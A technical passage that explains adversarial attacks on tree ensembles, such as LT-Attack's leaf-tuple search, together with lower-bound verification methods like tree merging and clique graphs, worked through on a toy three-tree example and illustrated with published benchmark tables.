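| A4 to A1 | $x_1$ in (1, 4], $x_2$ up to 3 | −3 | 1 |
| **A4 to A2** | **$x_1$ in (4, 5], $x_2$ up to 3** | **+3** | **4** |
| A4 to A3 | $x_1$ in (5, 6], $x_2$ up to 3 | −3 | 5 |
| B2 to B1 | none (invalid) | | |
| B2 to B3 | $x_1$ above 6, $x_2$ above 3 | +7 | 6 |
| C2 to C1 | none (invalid) | | |

The closest adversarial neighbour uses A2, so the distance falls from 6 to 4. This move jumps over the gap where $x_1$ is between 5 and 6. Binary search from the same starting point ended at $x_1 = 6$, because any small step to the left enters the gap.

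### Two simpler neighbourhoods

Zhang and colleagues compare their neighbourhood with two simpler ones. The first, NaiveFeature, moves the point out of its region along one feature at a time. NaiveFeature is fast because it gives at most $2d$ candidates for $d$ features, but reaching a leaf can require changing several features together. In the toy ensemble, it is stuck at distance 6 because moving left from $x_1 = 6$ enters the gap, and moving up past $x_2 = 3$ leaves the distance unchanged.

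The second, NaiveLeaf, tries every other leaf of every tree. For each one, it moves the point into that leaf's box and runs the whole ensemble to find which leaf the point now reaches in each of the other trees. One move can therefore change the leaves reached in several trees. With $K$ trees of depth $l$, an iteration takes on the order of $K \cdot 2^l \cdot Kl$ steps, or about 330 million for 400 trees of depth 8.

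The comparison used standard boosted models and 500 test inputs per dataset. Distances are Euclidean. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples.

| Dataset | NaiveFeature | NaiveLeaf | LT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.229 (0.069 s) | 0.081 (2.37 s) | 0.108 (0.105 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.181 (0.061 s) | 0.080 (3.93 s) | 0.096 (0.224 s) |
| HIGGS | 0.011 (0.023 s) | 0.008 (3.17 s) | 0.009 (0.031 s) |

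LT-Attack's distances are 13% to 33% larger than NaiveLeaf's, but it is 17 to 102 times faster. On the images, NaiveFeature is faster still, but its distances are about twice as large. Even NaiveLeaf is far from optimal on the digits, where the exact minimum distances have a mean of 0.043.

Zhang and colleagues explain the first difference by saying that LT-Attack searches a subset of NaiveLeaf's candidates. This is true if NaiveLeaf moves to the point in the new leaf's box closest to the current point, as their text describes. But their pseudocode moves each feature that has to change as close to $x_0$ as the new leaf allows, which can be further than the feature needs to move to enter the box.

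From the starting point $(7, 5)$, LT-Attack replaces A4 with A1 and goes straight to the nearest adversarial region, at distance 3. For the same leaf, however, the pseudocode sets $x_1$ to 0, which also changes tree C's output and makes the total negative. NaiveLeaf then stops at distance 4.

### Bound trees

Most leaf changes can't bring the region closer to $x_0$, and LT-Attack avoids checking them. Let $x'$ be the point of the current region closest to $x_0$, found by taking the closest value for each feature. A tree is a bound tree if $x'$ lies on an edge of its current leaf box. For A4, B2 and C2, the closest point is $(6, 0)$, counting the open end at 6 as part of the region. This point lies on the edge of A4. The edges of B2 are at $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the edge of C2 is at $x_1 = 1$, so A is the only bound tree.

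Zhang and colleagues prove that every neighbour closer to $x_0$ changes a bound tree:

1. If a neighbour is closer, at least one feature $j$ has a smaller gap in the neighbour's region than in the current one.
2. The current gap for $j$ is therefore above zero, so $x_{0,j}$ lies outside the current interval. Suppose it lies to the left. Then $x'_j$ equals the interval's left end.
3. The region is the intersection of the leaf boxes, so this left end is also the left end of some tree's leaf box. That tree is a bound tree.
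4. The neighbour contains points further left than this edge. Its leaf in that tree must be different, and since a neighbour changes only one tree, this is the tree it changes.

The same argument works if $x_{0,j}$ lies to the right. The search can therefore skip all other trees without missing an improvement.

For the l-infinity distance, even fewer trees matter because the distance is just the largest gap in any feature. An improvement must change a tree that bounds the feature with that gap. If two features tie for the largest gap and different trees bound them, no single leaf change can reduce the distance. Such ties are common in images, where many pixels share the same few grey values.

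### The loop and its cost

The attack repeats these steps:

1. Find the bound trees of the current tuple.
2. For each bound tree, intersect the leaf boxes of all the other trees.
3. Walk down the bound tree and collect every other leaf whose box overlaps this intersection. Each one gives a valid neighbour.
4. Discard the neighbours that are not adversarial.
5. Move to the closest one left if it is closer than the current tuple. Otherwise stop.

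For each feature, the attack keeps a sorted list of the boxes' left ends and another of their right ends, which saves time because it doesn't have to intersect hundreds of boxes from scratch for every bound tree. In the toy tuple A4, B2, C2, the left ends for $x_1$ are 6, 1 and −2, and the region starts at the largest of them. Removing tree A leaves 1 as the largest, so the other two boxes intersect where $x_1$ is above 1 and $x_2$ is at most 3. All three other leaves of tree A overlap this area.

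The box of a leaf at depth $l$ has at most $l$ finite edges, so adding or removing the box takes on the order of $l \log K$ steps. Walking down a tree takes at most about $2^l$ steps. The attack computes the new total without querying the model again, by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new leaf's value. It can update the distance in about $l$ steps, since only the features tested on the paths to the old and new leaves can change.

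A tree also has at most $2^{\min(k,l)} - 1$ neighbours, where $k$ is the number of its thresholds that fall inside the intersection of the other boxes. Tree A has three thresholds inside the intersection, so the bound is seven, but it has only three neighbours because all the thresholds apply to the same feature.

The loop always ends, because every move reduces the distance and there are finitely many tuples.

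### Where the search stops

After the first move from $(7, 1)$, the search is at A2, B2, C2, with distance 4 and total +3. Tree A is still the only bound tree. Changing A2 to A1 would reduce the distance, but the total would drop to −3, which is not adversarial. A3 is not adversarial either, and A4 is further away, so the search stops with a distance ratio of 1.33. The nearest adversarial region, A1, B3, C2, differs from the current one in two trees.

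Changing B first gives A2, B3, C2, which is adversarial with a total of +7. Changing A2 to A1 would then reduce the distance to 3. But the first change leaves the distance at 4, and the search accepts only improvements. Allowing moves that don't change the distance would solve this case, but the search would then need a way to avoid cycling through the same tuples.

The search from $(2, 9)$ begins in the nearest adversarial region. Trees B and C are bound, at $x_2 = 3$ and $x_1 = 1$. Changing B3 to B2 gives a total of −3, and changing C2 to C1 gives −2. Neither is adversarial, so the search stops at 3, which is $r^*$.

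### Random starts and random noise

The result of LT-Attack depends on the starting point, so the attack runs from 20 starting points and keeps the best result. To create each one, it adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to every feature of $x_0$, and repeats this until the label flips. It then moves the point towards $x_0$ with a fine-grained binary search before changing any leaves.

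This first search usually helps but can also make the result worse. From $(7, 5)$, it ends near $(4, 2.9)$, in the region where the leaf search gets stuck at distance 4. Without the first search, one leaf change would have reached distance 3.

The toy example gives a rough idea of what 20 starts achieve. Suppose we divide all its features by 10, which puts them on a scale similar to the experiments'. If the line search finds the first point where the label flips, about a third of the starts lead to $r^*$ and the rest get stuck at the equivalent of 4 on the original scale. The chance that all 20 get stuck is about 0.03%. On a large ensemble, the share of good starts can be far smaller.

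When the search gets stuck, LT-Attack tries random noise. Each feature has a 10% chance of moving to a nearby value drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If one of 300 attempts gives a closer adversarial example, the search continues from there. In the toy ensemble, escaping from distance 4 requires both features to change at once. This happens in 1% of attempts, so there is a 95% chance that it happens at least once in 300. But $x_2$ also has to rise by more than 3, so success depends on the spread of the noise, which the paper doesn't specify.

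On images, the noise reduces the mean Euclidean distance from 0.108 to 0.072 on MNIST and from 0.096 to 0.073 on Fashion-MNIST. It also roughly doubles the run times, to 0.243 and 0.400 seconds. These distances are smaller than NaiveLeaf's in the comparison above, which used no noise, and the attack takes about a tenth of the time.

### Ties, duplicate thresholds and early stopping

If several neighbours have the same l-infinity distance, the attack chooses the one with the smallest Euclidean distance, which favours changes that also reduce the smaller gaps. Suppose two features tie for the largest gap, at 0.3, and different trees bound them. Reducing one gap and then the other would lower the l-infinity distance, but the first step leaves it unchanged. The pseudocode continues only if the l-infinity distance falls, so it would stop here unless the implementation also uses the Euclidean distance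 for that test.

Duplicate thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose we add a tree to the toy ensemble that splits $x_1$ at 4 and gives 0 on both sides. The ensemble's predictions stay the same, but the search can no longer go from A2, B3, C2 to the nearest adversarial region with one leaf change, because tree A's new leaf would require $x_1$ to be at most 4 while the added tree's current leaf requires it to be above 4. LT-Attack therefore allows several trees to change leaves together if the same threshold causes all the changes.

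The attack also saves time by checking the features in order of their gaps, largest first. If changing trees that bound the first feature gives an improvement, it doesn't check the others. This may change the path the search takes, but the search still has to check all the features before it stops.

### What the convergence theorem covers

When the search stops, no single leaf change gives a closer adversarial region. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no valid combination of leaf changes does so if each change on its own would bring the region closer to $x_0$, whether or not that change alone gives an adversarial region.

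The proof uses the fact that the ensemble adds up its trees' outputs. Suppose $x_0$ is in class −1, so adversarial regions have a total above 0. Let $T > 0$ be the current total, and suppose some combination of these changes is adversarial, so that

$$T + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_m > 0,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the effect of the $i$-th change on the total. Now make only the change with the largest $\delta_i$. If this $\delta_i$ is zero or positive, the total stays above 0. If it is negative, all the others are too, so making one change lowers the total by no more than making all of them, and the total again stays above 0. Either way, this single change gives a closer adversarial region, and the search would not have stopped.

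The published proof chooses this change from all the trees, including those whose leaf stays the same and whose $\delta$ is therefore zero. It should choose only from trees whose leaf changes, since otherwise it may choose no change.

The theorem covers only changes that bring the region closer on their own. At A2, B2, C2, the change to A1 does this, but the change to B3 adds 4 to the total without affecting the distance. Changing to A1 after that subtracts 6 from the total. The optimum needs both changes, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

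The attack does not guarantee a distance ratio either. If leaf A2 began at $x_1 = 400$ instead of 4, with A3 and A4 further out, a search that reached A2, B2, C2 would stop at distance 400 while $r^*$ was still 3. The reduction from 3-SAT shows that no fast attack can guarantee a ratio unless 3-SAT itself has a fast algorithm.

### How far the search ends from the optimum

Zhang and colleagues tested the search on nine standard boosted models, without random noise. The last two columns give the median number of trees in which the attack's tuple differs from the optimal one found by integer programming, before and after the leaf search.

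| Dataset | Trees | Iterations | Bound trees | Neighbours per iteration | Trees that differ, before | Trees that differ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 3 | 0 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 26.5 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 10 | 3 |
| webspam | 100 | 100.7 | 37.0 | 129.7 | 56 | 16 |
| covtype | 160 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 23 | 9 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 107.1 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 62 | 23 |
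| MNIST, ten digits | 400 | 159.4 | 124.7 | 367.9 | 115 | 33 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 236.8 | 149.1 | 717.4 | 174 | 56 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 121.7 | 374.2 | 256.5 | 490 | 172 |

The ten-digit model has 200 trees for each digit, or 2,000 in total. The table counts only the trees for the original digit and the digit predicted at the start, because the prediction changes as soon as the second digit's total exceeds the first's.

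On this model, an iteration checks about 368 neighbours, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the work of one full model query. Over 159 iterations, the attack checks about 59,000 tuples, out of up to $256^{400}$ (roughly $10^{963}$) leaf combinations.

On the digits 2 and 6, the table lists fewer neighbours than bound trees. This doesn't fit the simple description of the neighbourhood, in which every bound tree should contribute at least one neighbour if thresholds are distinct. Early stopping could explain the difference, and so could duplicate thresholds, because one move then changes many trees.

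The leaf search removes more than half of the differences from the optimum on every model except breast cancer, where the median is zero from the start. The remaining differences are large on the image models, but they don't directly measure distance. Many tuples can have the same l-infinity distance, so a search may reach $r^*$ in a tuple that differs from the solver's.

On the breast cancer dataset, the largest difference after the search is zero, so the attack should always have found the optimum. But in the main results, which include random noise, the attack's mean l-infinity distance on this dataset is 6% above the exact one. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

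Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many leaves would have to change at once to get from the final tuple to the optimum, if every step had to be valid, adversarial and closer. They tried 200 random orders of changes for each input and recorded the smallest group size that worked. The median was 7 on the ten-digit model and 8 on HIGGS. On HIGGS, about three more steps would then reach the optimum for half of the inputs.

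However, this doesn't make a larger neighbourhood practical, because there are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose 8 trees out of 300, even before choosing their leaves. The estimate also uses the known optimum to choose the steps, but a greedy search might take a different path.

### Identical predictions from different trees

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked whether the attack is robust to changes in tree structure, since different trees can compute the same function. Reordering the internal tests does not change the neighbourhood if the leaf boxes stay the same, but dividing the function differently among the trees can.

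Suppose we replace tree A with two trees, D and E:

| $x_1$ | up to 4 | (4, 5] | (5, 6] | above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree D | −4 | +2 | −4 | −4 |
| Tree E | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| D + E | −4 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

The sum equals tree A everywhere, so all predictions and $r^*$ stay the same. But the leaf search from $(7, 1)$ now stops at distance 6. Only tree E is bound there, and its other leaf leads into the gap, where the total is −3. To cross the gap, D and E would have to change leaves at the same time.

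Merging trees has the opposite effect. If we combined A and B into one tree with a leaf for every overlapping pair of their leaves, the search could go from distance 4 to 3 in a single change. LT-Attack can therefore find a larger distance when the same function is spread over more trees, even though the model is no more robust.

Another reviewer objected that the paper compared the attack's C++ code with Python implementations of other attacks. The published paper reports that Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and the Cube attack spent 57% to 73% of their time on Fashion-MNIST inside XGBoost's C++ code. Removing all the Python overhead would therefore make them at most 1.75 times faster.

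A third reviewer questioned whether real attackers care about making the smallest possible change, unless its size affects their costs. The objection is fair when the attack is used to model spammers or fraudsters, but it doesn't apply when the attack is used to estimate $r^*$. The reviewer suggested judging attacks by whether their examples also fool other models or keep their malicious function, but these properties are separate from the size of the change.

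### Trying up to 1,000 starts

In *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pigmans (2024) tested how much the starting points matter in LT-Attack. He used the same nine models and attacked the first 100 test inputs of each dataset. The mean distance kept falling as he increased the number of starts per input from 2 to 100, or to 50 on the image models, except on the breast cancer dataset, where the attack had already reached the optimum.

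He then ran the attack from 1,000 starts for each input and compared the results with exact distances. On breast cancer, the attack found the optimum from every start for most inputs, and no input needed more than 50 starts on average. On the ten-digit MNIST model, none of the starts found the optimum for most inputs. Every dataset had some inputs for which any start worked. Running 20 starts for every input therefore wastes time on the easy inputs and misses the optimum for many of the hard ones.

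Changing the random distribution brought no reliable gain. On breast cancer and MNIST, a standard deviation of 0.2 was worse than the default of 1 on the inputs where every setting worked. Its mean distance had at first looked much better because the attack found no adversarial start for some inputs, which tended to have large minimal distances and were left out of the mean. On ijcnn, starting further from the input helped on the first 100 test inputs but not on the next 100.

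Pigmans also tried starts in fixed directions, where every feature moves up or down by the same amount. On breast cancer, with 10 features, trying all 1,024 combinations of up and down gave worse results than 50 random starts. On diabetes, with 8 features, trying all 256 combinations did about as well as 50 random starts. He suggests that random starts may do better because they leave some features almost unchanged.

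Reusing starting points that had worked well for earlier inputs of the same class gave mixed results. After attacks on 100 other inputs, five reused starting points did about as well as 50 random ones on the breast cancer dataset. They did slightly better than five random ones on ijcnn and almost the same on MNIST.

### Smoothing the trees

The tree structure can also help an attacker in a different way. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace every yes-or-no test with a gradual one, so that gradient descent works again. An input goes to the right of a threshold $v$ on feature $j$ with weight

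$$\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{x_j - v}{\tau \sigma_j}\right),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and $\tau$, called the temperature, controls the smoothness. The smoothed output is the average of the leaf values, each weighted by the product of the weights along its path.

If $\tau\sigma_j = 1$ for both toy features, the gradient of the smoothed total at $x_0$ is about $(0.29, 0.16)$, which points up and to the right, towards the nearest adversarial region. With $\tau\sigma_j = 0.25$, the gradient is about $(0.21, 0.0001)$, so the attack gets almost no information about $x_2$. At a lower temperature, the smoothed total follows the real trees more closely, but the flat areas return.

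Castiglione and colleagues add random noise to one feature at a time to help the search leave flat areas. To save time, they can also compute the gradient by following one randomly chosen path per tree instead of all the paths.

The experiments measure accuracy after the attack and limit how much each feature can change based on its distribution in the training data. On a random forest that predicts salaries, accuracy falls from 77.6% to 7.1% at the smallest limit. Two generic score-based attacks lower it to 7.6% and 7.2%, so access to the trees gives almost no advantage here. The experiments don't measure minimal distances, so they don't show how close the method comes to $r^*$ or how it compares with LT-Attack.

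### Leaf tuples as a warning sign

Defenders can use leaf tuples too. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) compares the combination of leaves that a new input reaches with the combinations reached by training examples. An input whose combination differs substantially from those is more likely to be adversarial. In the paper's experiments with three kinds of tree ensemble, this method detected adversarial examples better than existing methods did.

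LT-Attack can enter regions without training examples, so such a detector might flag many of its results. These results would still give valid upper bounds on $r^*$ for the ensemble itself. To measure the robustness of the ensemble and detector together, the search would have to reject every tuple that the detector flags. Adding this check to the loop is easy, but the convergence theorem would no longer apply, because a combination of changes could pass the detector even if each change alone failed.

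## Lower bounds from verification

When LT-Attack starts from $(7, 1)$ in the toy ensemble, it stops at distance 4, but this doesn't rule out a closer adversarial region. An exact solver can determine whether one exists, but it may take too long on a large model. Zhang and colleagues needed 52 minutes per input on the boosted HIGGS model with 300 trees.

Verification can often give a lower bound on $r^*$ with much less computation than finding $r^*$ exactly. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance $u$ and a verifier proves that no adversarial example lies within distance $l$, the attack's distance ratio is at most $u/l$, even if $r^*$ is unknown.

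### Adding up each tree's worst case

The worst total within a radius is hard to find because a single input has to produce the outputs of all the trees. Andriushchenko and Hein drop this requirement. They let the adversary choose a different point for each tree and add up the worst results:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,F(x_0+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,v^{(k)}(x_0+\delta),$$

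where $y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. The left side is the smallest margin that any real input within the radius can have. The right side can't be larger, because an adversary who may choose a separate point for each tree may also choose the same point for all of them. If the right side is positive, the input is safe at radius $\epsilon$. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

In the toy example $y$ is −1, so the smallest margin corresponds to the highest total. These are the highest values each tree can give within a radius of $x_0$:

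| Radius | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| above 1, below 2 | −4 | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| from 2 to 4 | −4 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

The sum is negative for every radius below 2, so $r^* \ge 2$. It becomes positive at radius 2 because leaf B1 of tree B becomes reachable. The sum counts both B1 and tree C's best leaf, although no input can reach both, since B1 needs $x_1 \le -2$ and tree C's best leaf needs $x_1 > 1$. Combined with the attack's result, the bound gives $2 \le r^* \le 4$, so the distance ratio is at most 2.

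The bound is fast to compute because the algorithm never combines leaves from different trees. For each tree, it visits the leaves that a perturbed input could reach and keeps the worst value, which takes time proportional to the number of leaves. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 has at most 16,000 leaves. With more than two classes, the algorithm compares the predicted class with each of the others, using the trees of both classes and reversing the sign of one class's leaf values.

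Andriushchenko and Hein's robust training minimises a loss based on this bound. It stores the sum for each training example, so each new tree adds only one term.

### Exact answers for one-split trees

A tree with a single split, called a decision stump, tests only one feature. If every tree in an ensemble is a stump, we can group the trees by feature and write the total as

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} F_j(x_j),$$

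where $F_j$ adds up all the stumps that test feature $j$. Under the l-infinity distance, changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The adversary can therefore choose the worst value of each feature separately, and these values together form a real input. The inequality becomes an equality:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,F(x_0+\delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \min_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} y\,F_j(x_{0,j}+\delta_j).$$

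The algorithm of Andriushchenko and Hein finds the worst value of one feature by sorting the thresholds within the perturbation radius, then going through them from left to right while keeping a running total of the jumps in the model's output. Sorting is the slowest part, so checking one radius takes $O(T \log T)$ time for $T$ stumps.

Suppose we remove the second split from tree B, so that it gives −1 when $x_2 \le 3$ and +3 otherwise. Tree A tests only $x_1$, so we can write it as three stumps that add +6, −6 and +6 at the thresholds 4, 5 and 6 to a starting value of −4. Within radius 3, trees A and C together contribute at most −2, and B contributes −1. Just above radius 3, B contributes +3 and the total reaches +1. This gives $r^* = 3$ without a search over leaf tuples. In the original tree B, one leaf depends on both features, so we can't choose their values separately.

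This method also avoids some of the contradictions in the tree-by-tree bound. If one stump raises the total only when $x_1 \le -2$ and another only when $x_1 > 1$, the tree-by-tree bound counts both increases. Grouping the stumps by feature forces them to use the same value of $x_1$.

To find $r^*$ itself, we only need to check the radii at which the adversary can cross a new threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein check them in increasing order until the label flips, which takes $O(T^2 \log T)$ time. A binary search over these radii would need far fewer checks, since a larger radius can only help the adversary.

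Checking a robust model with 16 stumps on the 271,617 inputs of the cod-rna test set took 69 milliseconds, compared with 6.5 minutes for a general integer-programming solver. However, stumps can't represent interactions between features, which can reduce accuracy. On the digits 2 and 6, the robust stumps misclassify 3.0% of unchanged images and 9.2% under the worst change of up to 0.3 per pixel. For robust trees of depth 4, these error rates are 0.7% and 3.8%.

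### How tight the tree-by-tree bound is

Andriushchenko and Hein compare the resulting upper bound on the robust error with the exact error, for the same models on which they tested the Cube attack. The table shows their results in per cent for trees of depth 4:

| Dataset (radius) | Standard: exact | Standard: bound | Robust: exact | Robust: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
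| Diabetes (0.05) | 55.2 | 61.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna (0.025) | 41.6 | 47.1 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 (0.3) | 90.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 (0.3) | 89.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| FMNIST shoes (0.1) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| GTS, 100 or roadworks (8/255) | 6.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| GTS, 30 or 70 (8/255) | 31.4 | 32.6 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

On the standard model for the digits 2 and 6, the bound of 100% means that the test proved none of the 1,990 images safe. According to the exact result, about 207 are safe. If the exact result understates the error, as the comparison with the Cube attack suggested, fewer images are safe and the bound is closer to the true error. On the robust model, the bound and the exact result differ by only 0.3 percentage points, or about six images.

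The bound is tight on all 24 robust models (depths 2, 4 and 8), with a gap of at most 0.9 points. On standard models, it can get much looser as the trees get deeper. For cod-rna, the gap grows from 2.2 points at depth 2 to 5.5 at depth 4 and 12.3 at depth 8. Deeper trees have more leaves and more conditions on each leaf, so the worst leaves of different trees are more likely to have conflicting conditions.

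Robust training may help by minimising a loss based on the bound and by moving thresholds out of reach. If only one leaf of a tree is within reach, the bound uses the correct value for that tree. Minimising the bound does not seem essential, since the largest gap at depth 4 for the models trained on Cube examples is 0.8 points. But most of these models have very few trees, which also allows fewer contradictions.

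The gap between the bound and the exact error is wider for the robust ten-class models. The bound is 15.8% on MNIST and 25.9% on Fashion-MNIST, while the exact errors are 12.5% and 23.2%. The bound took less than 5 seconds to compute for each test set, while the exact calculation took 5.5 days for MNIST and 3.3 days for Fashion-MNIST.

Combining the bound with an attack can make the exact calculation unnecessary. For the robust model on shoes, the Cube attack and the bound place the error between 7.7% and 8.1%. For the standard model on the digits 1 and 5, they place it between 59.1% and 96.0%, a range too wide to be of much use.

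### Leaves as nodes in a graph

To tighten the bound, a verifier has to rule out combinations of leaves that no single input can reach. Chen and colleagues use a graph to represent which leaves are compatible. Its nodes are the leaves reachable within a given radius, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves of different trees.

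A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are joined. A clique with one leaf from each tree is a valid leaf tuple, because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. The set of points within the radius is also a box, and it overlaps every leaf in the graph, so the leaves in the clique share a point within the radius.

At radius 3, the toy graph contains A1, B1, B2, C1 and C2. Every two leaves from different trees overlap, except B1 and C2. This leaves three cliques:

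| Clique | Total |
|---|---|
| A1, B1, C1 | −2 |
| A1, B2, C1 | −6 |
| A1, B2, C2 | −3 |

No total is above 0, so radius 3 is safe. The tree-by-tree bound amounts to adding the missing edge between B1 and C2, which creates a fourth clique with a total of +1.

Finding the clique with the highest total is an exact method. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues give its running time as

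$$\min\{O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

With 100 trees of 32 leaves and two features, the first expression is about $10^{150}$, but the second is about 41 million. The problem is therefore manageable when there are very few features. This is consistent with its NP-completeness, since the reduction from 3-SAT uses one feature per variable. For images with 784 pixels, neither expression gives a practical limit.

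### Merging groups of trees

On a large ensemble, Chen and colleagues don't look for complete cliques straight away. They merge small groups of trees and calculate a bound after each round:

1. Divide the trees into small groups, for example of two to four trees.
2. Within each group, find every combination of overlapping leaves, one from each tree. Replace each combination with a single node whose box is the intersection of the leaf boxes and whose value is the sum of the leaf values.
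3. Add up the highest values of all the groups. If the prediction can't flip even with this sum, the radius is safe.
4. Otherwise, treat each group as a single tree and repeat, until one group remains or the time runs out.

The second step is efficient because the intersection of two boxes is itself a box. To add a third tree, the algorithm compares that tree's leaves with the merged boxes, without returning to the original two trees.

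Merging trees B and C of the toy ensemble leaves three combinations at radius 3. B1 with C1 gives +2, B2 with C1 gives −2, and B2 with C2 gives +1. Tree A adds −4, so the highest sum is −2 and the radius is safe. Just beyond radius 3, B3 with C2 gives +5 and the sum rises to +1. Merging therefore raises the lower bound from 2 to 3. With the attack's result, this gives $3 \le r^* \le 4$, so the distance ratio is at most 1.33.

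The bound depends on which trees we merge. If we merge A with B instead, A1 and B1 give −1 at radius 2, and C still adds +2, so the bound stays at 2. Merging A with C doesn't help either. The algorithm groups the trees in the order it receives them, so a different order can give a different bound. Once all the trees are in one group, the result is exact whatever the order.

Chen and colleagues also describe a slightly better way to add up the groups. It finds the highest-value path through them, checking for overlap only between each group and the next. With the toy trees in the order A, B, C, this gives a bound of 3 without any merging, because the path can't go from B1 to C2. In the order B, A, C, the path can go from B1 through A1 to C2, and the bound is only 2.

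More merging never loosens the bound, because the highest value of a merged group can't exceed the sum of its parts' highest values. On a standard diabetes model with 20 trees, the bound converges to the exact distance as the number of rounds increases. The number of nodes can grow exponentially, so on large models the algorithm usually has to stop early. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), which introduces the search method Veritas, calls this approach Merge.

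Each run tests one radius, so Chen and colleagues use a ten-step binary search to find the largest radius they can prove safe. A proof for one radius also covers any smaller radius, because fewer leaves are within reach. This makes the search more reliable than a binary search with the Cube attack, which can fail at one radius and succeed at a smaller one.

The method works for any box of allowed changes, so each feature can have its own limit. If the attacker can't change $x_2$ in the toy ensemble, the attacker can't reach leaf B3, and merging B and C gives a lower bound of 4, which is exact. Chen and colleagues also apply the method to one pixel at a time, and prove for some pixels of a digit image that no change to that pixel alone can alter the prediction.

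### Speed and tightness on larger models

The method gives much better lower bounds than the first relaxation of the integer program. On the two models for the digits 2 and 6, the relaxation reached only 28% and 12% of the exact distance. Merging reached 81% on the standard model in 0.6 seconds and 98% on the robust one in 3.7 seconds.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on nine standard and nine robustly trained boosted models. Its mean lower bound was 66% to 100% of the exact mean on the standard models and 70% to 100% on the robust ones. It was faster than integer programming on every model. On the standard HIGGS model, it cut the mean time per input from 68 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

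### The gaps on either side of the exact distance

Zhang and colleagues used these models to compare LT-Attack with the exact distance and the lower bound from verification. The tables give mean l-infinity distances. The last column shows which gap is larger, the one between the lower bound and the exact distance or the one between the exact distance and the larger distance found by LT-Attack.

For standard models:

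| Dataset | Lower bound | Exact $r^*$ | LT-Attack | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 | above |
| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.059 | below |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 | above |
| ijcnn | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.033 | below |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | above |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.028 | above |
| webspam | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | below |
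| covtype | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.032 | below |
| HIGGS | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | below |

For robustly trained models:

| Dataset | Lower bound | Exact $r^*$ | LT-Attack | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.414 | 0.415 | 0.415 | below |
| Diabetes | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.122 | below |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.311 | 0.317 | 0.331 | above |
| ijcnn | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.038 | below |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.298 | below (slightly) |
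| Fashion-MNIST | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.098 | above |
| webspam | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.016 | below |
| covtype | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.047 | below |
| HIGGS | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.010 | below |

On the standard ten-digit model, the lower bound is 0.003 below the exact mean, while the attack's mean is 0.015 above it. On covtype, the lower bound is 0.007 below and the attack's mean is 0.004 above. On the robust ten-digit model, the gaps are almost equal, at 0.023 below and 0.020 above.

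The attack's upper bound is usually the looser of the two bounds on images, while verification's lower bound is usually looser on tabular data. One possible reason is that tabular models have far fewer features, so many trees test the same ones. Leaves from different trees then contradict each other more often, and a few rounds of merging remove only some of these contradictions. On images, an attack may have to change many pixels, and with them the leaves reached in many trees, to find the optimum.

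Small gaps in these tables may be due to sampling. The exact means for MNIST with ten digits, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS come from 50 inputs, while the bounds come from 500. Chen and colleagues report an exact mean of 0.011 for the same standard ten-digit MNIST model, also from 50 images. With that figure, the gap below the exact distance disappears, but the gap above it remains large.

When the exact distance is unknown, we can divide the attack's mean distance by the lower bound. This gives 1.17 for the robust ten-digit model, so the attack's mean distance is at most about 17% too large. The ratio is 2.6 for the standard model and 1.5 for the standard covtype model. Dividing by the exact means instead gives 1.07, 2.1 and 1.1. If all the means cover the same inputs, the ratio to the lower bound never understates how much too large the attack's mean distance is.

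A wide gap between the two bounds can come from a loose lower bound rather than a weak attack. On the standard webspam model, the attack's mean is about five times the lower bound but only 1.25 times the exact mean, so most of the gap comes from verification. To find out which bound is loose, we can merge more trees during verification or run the attack from more starting points and see which bound moves.

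### Verification since 2025

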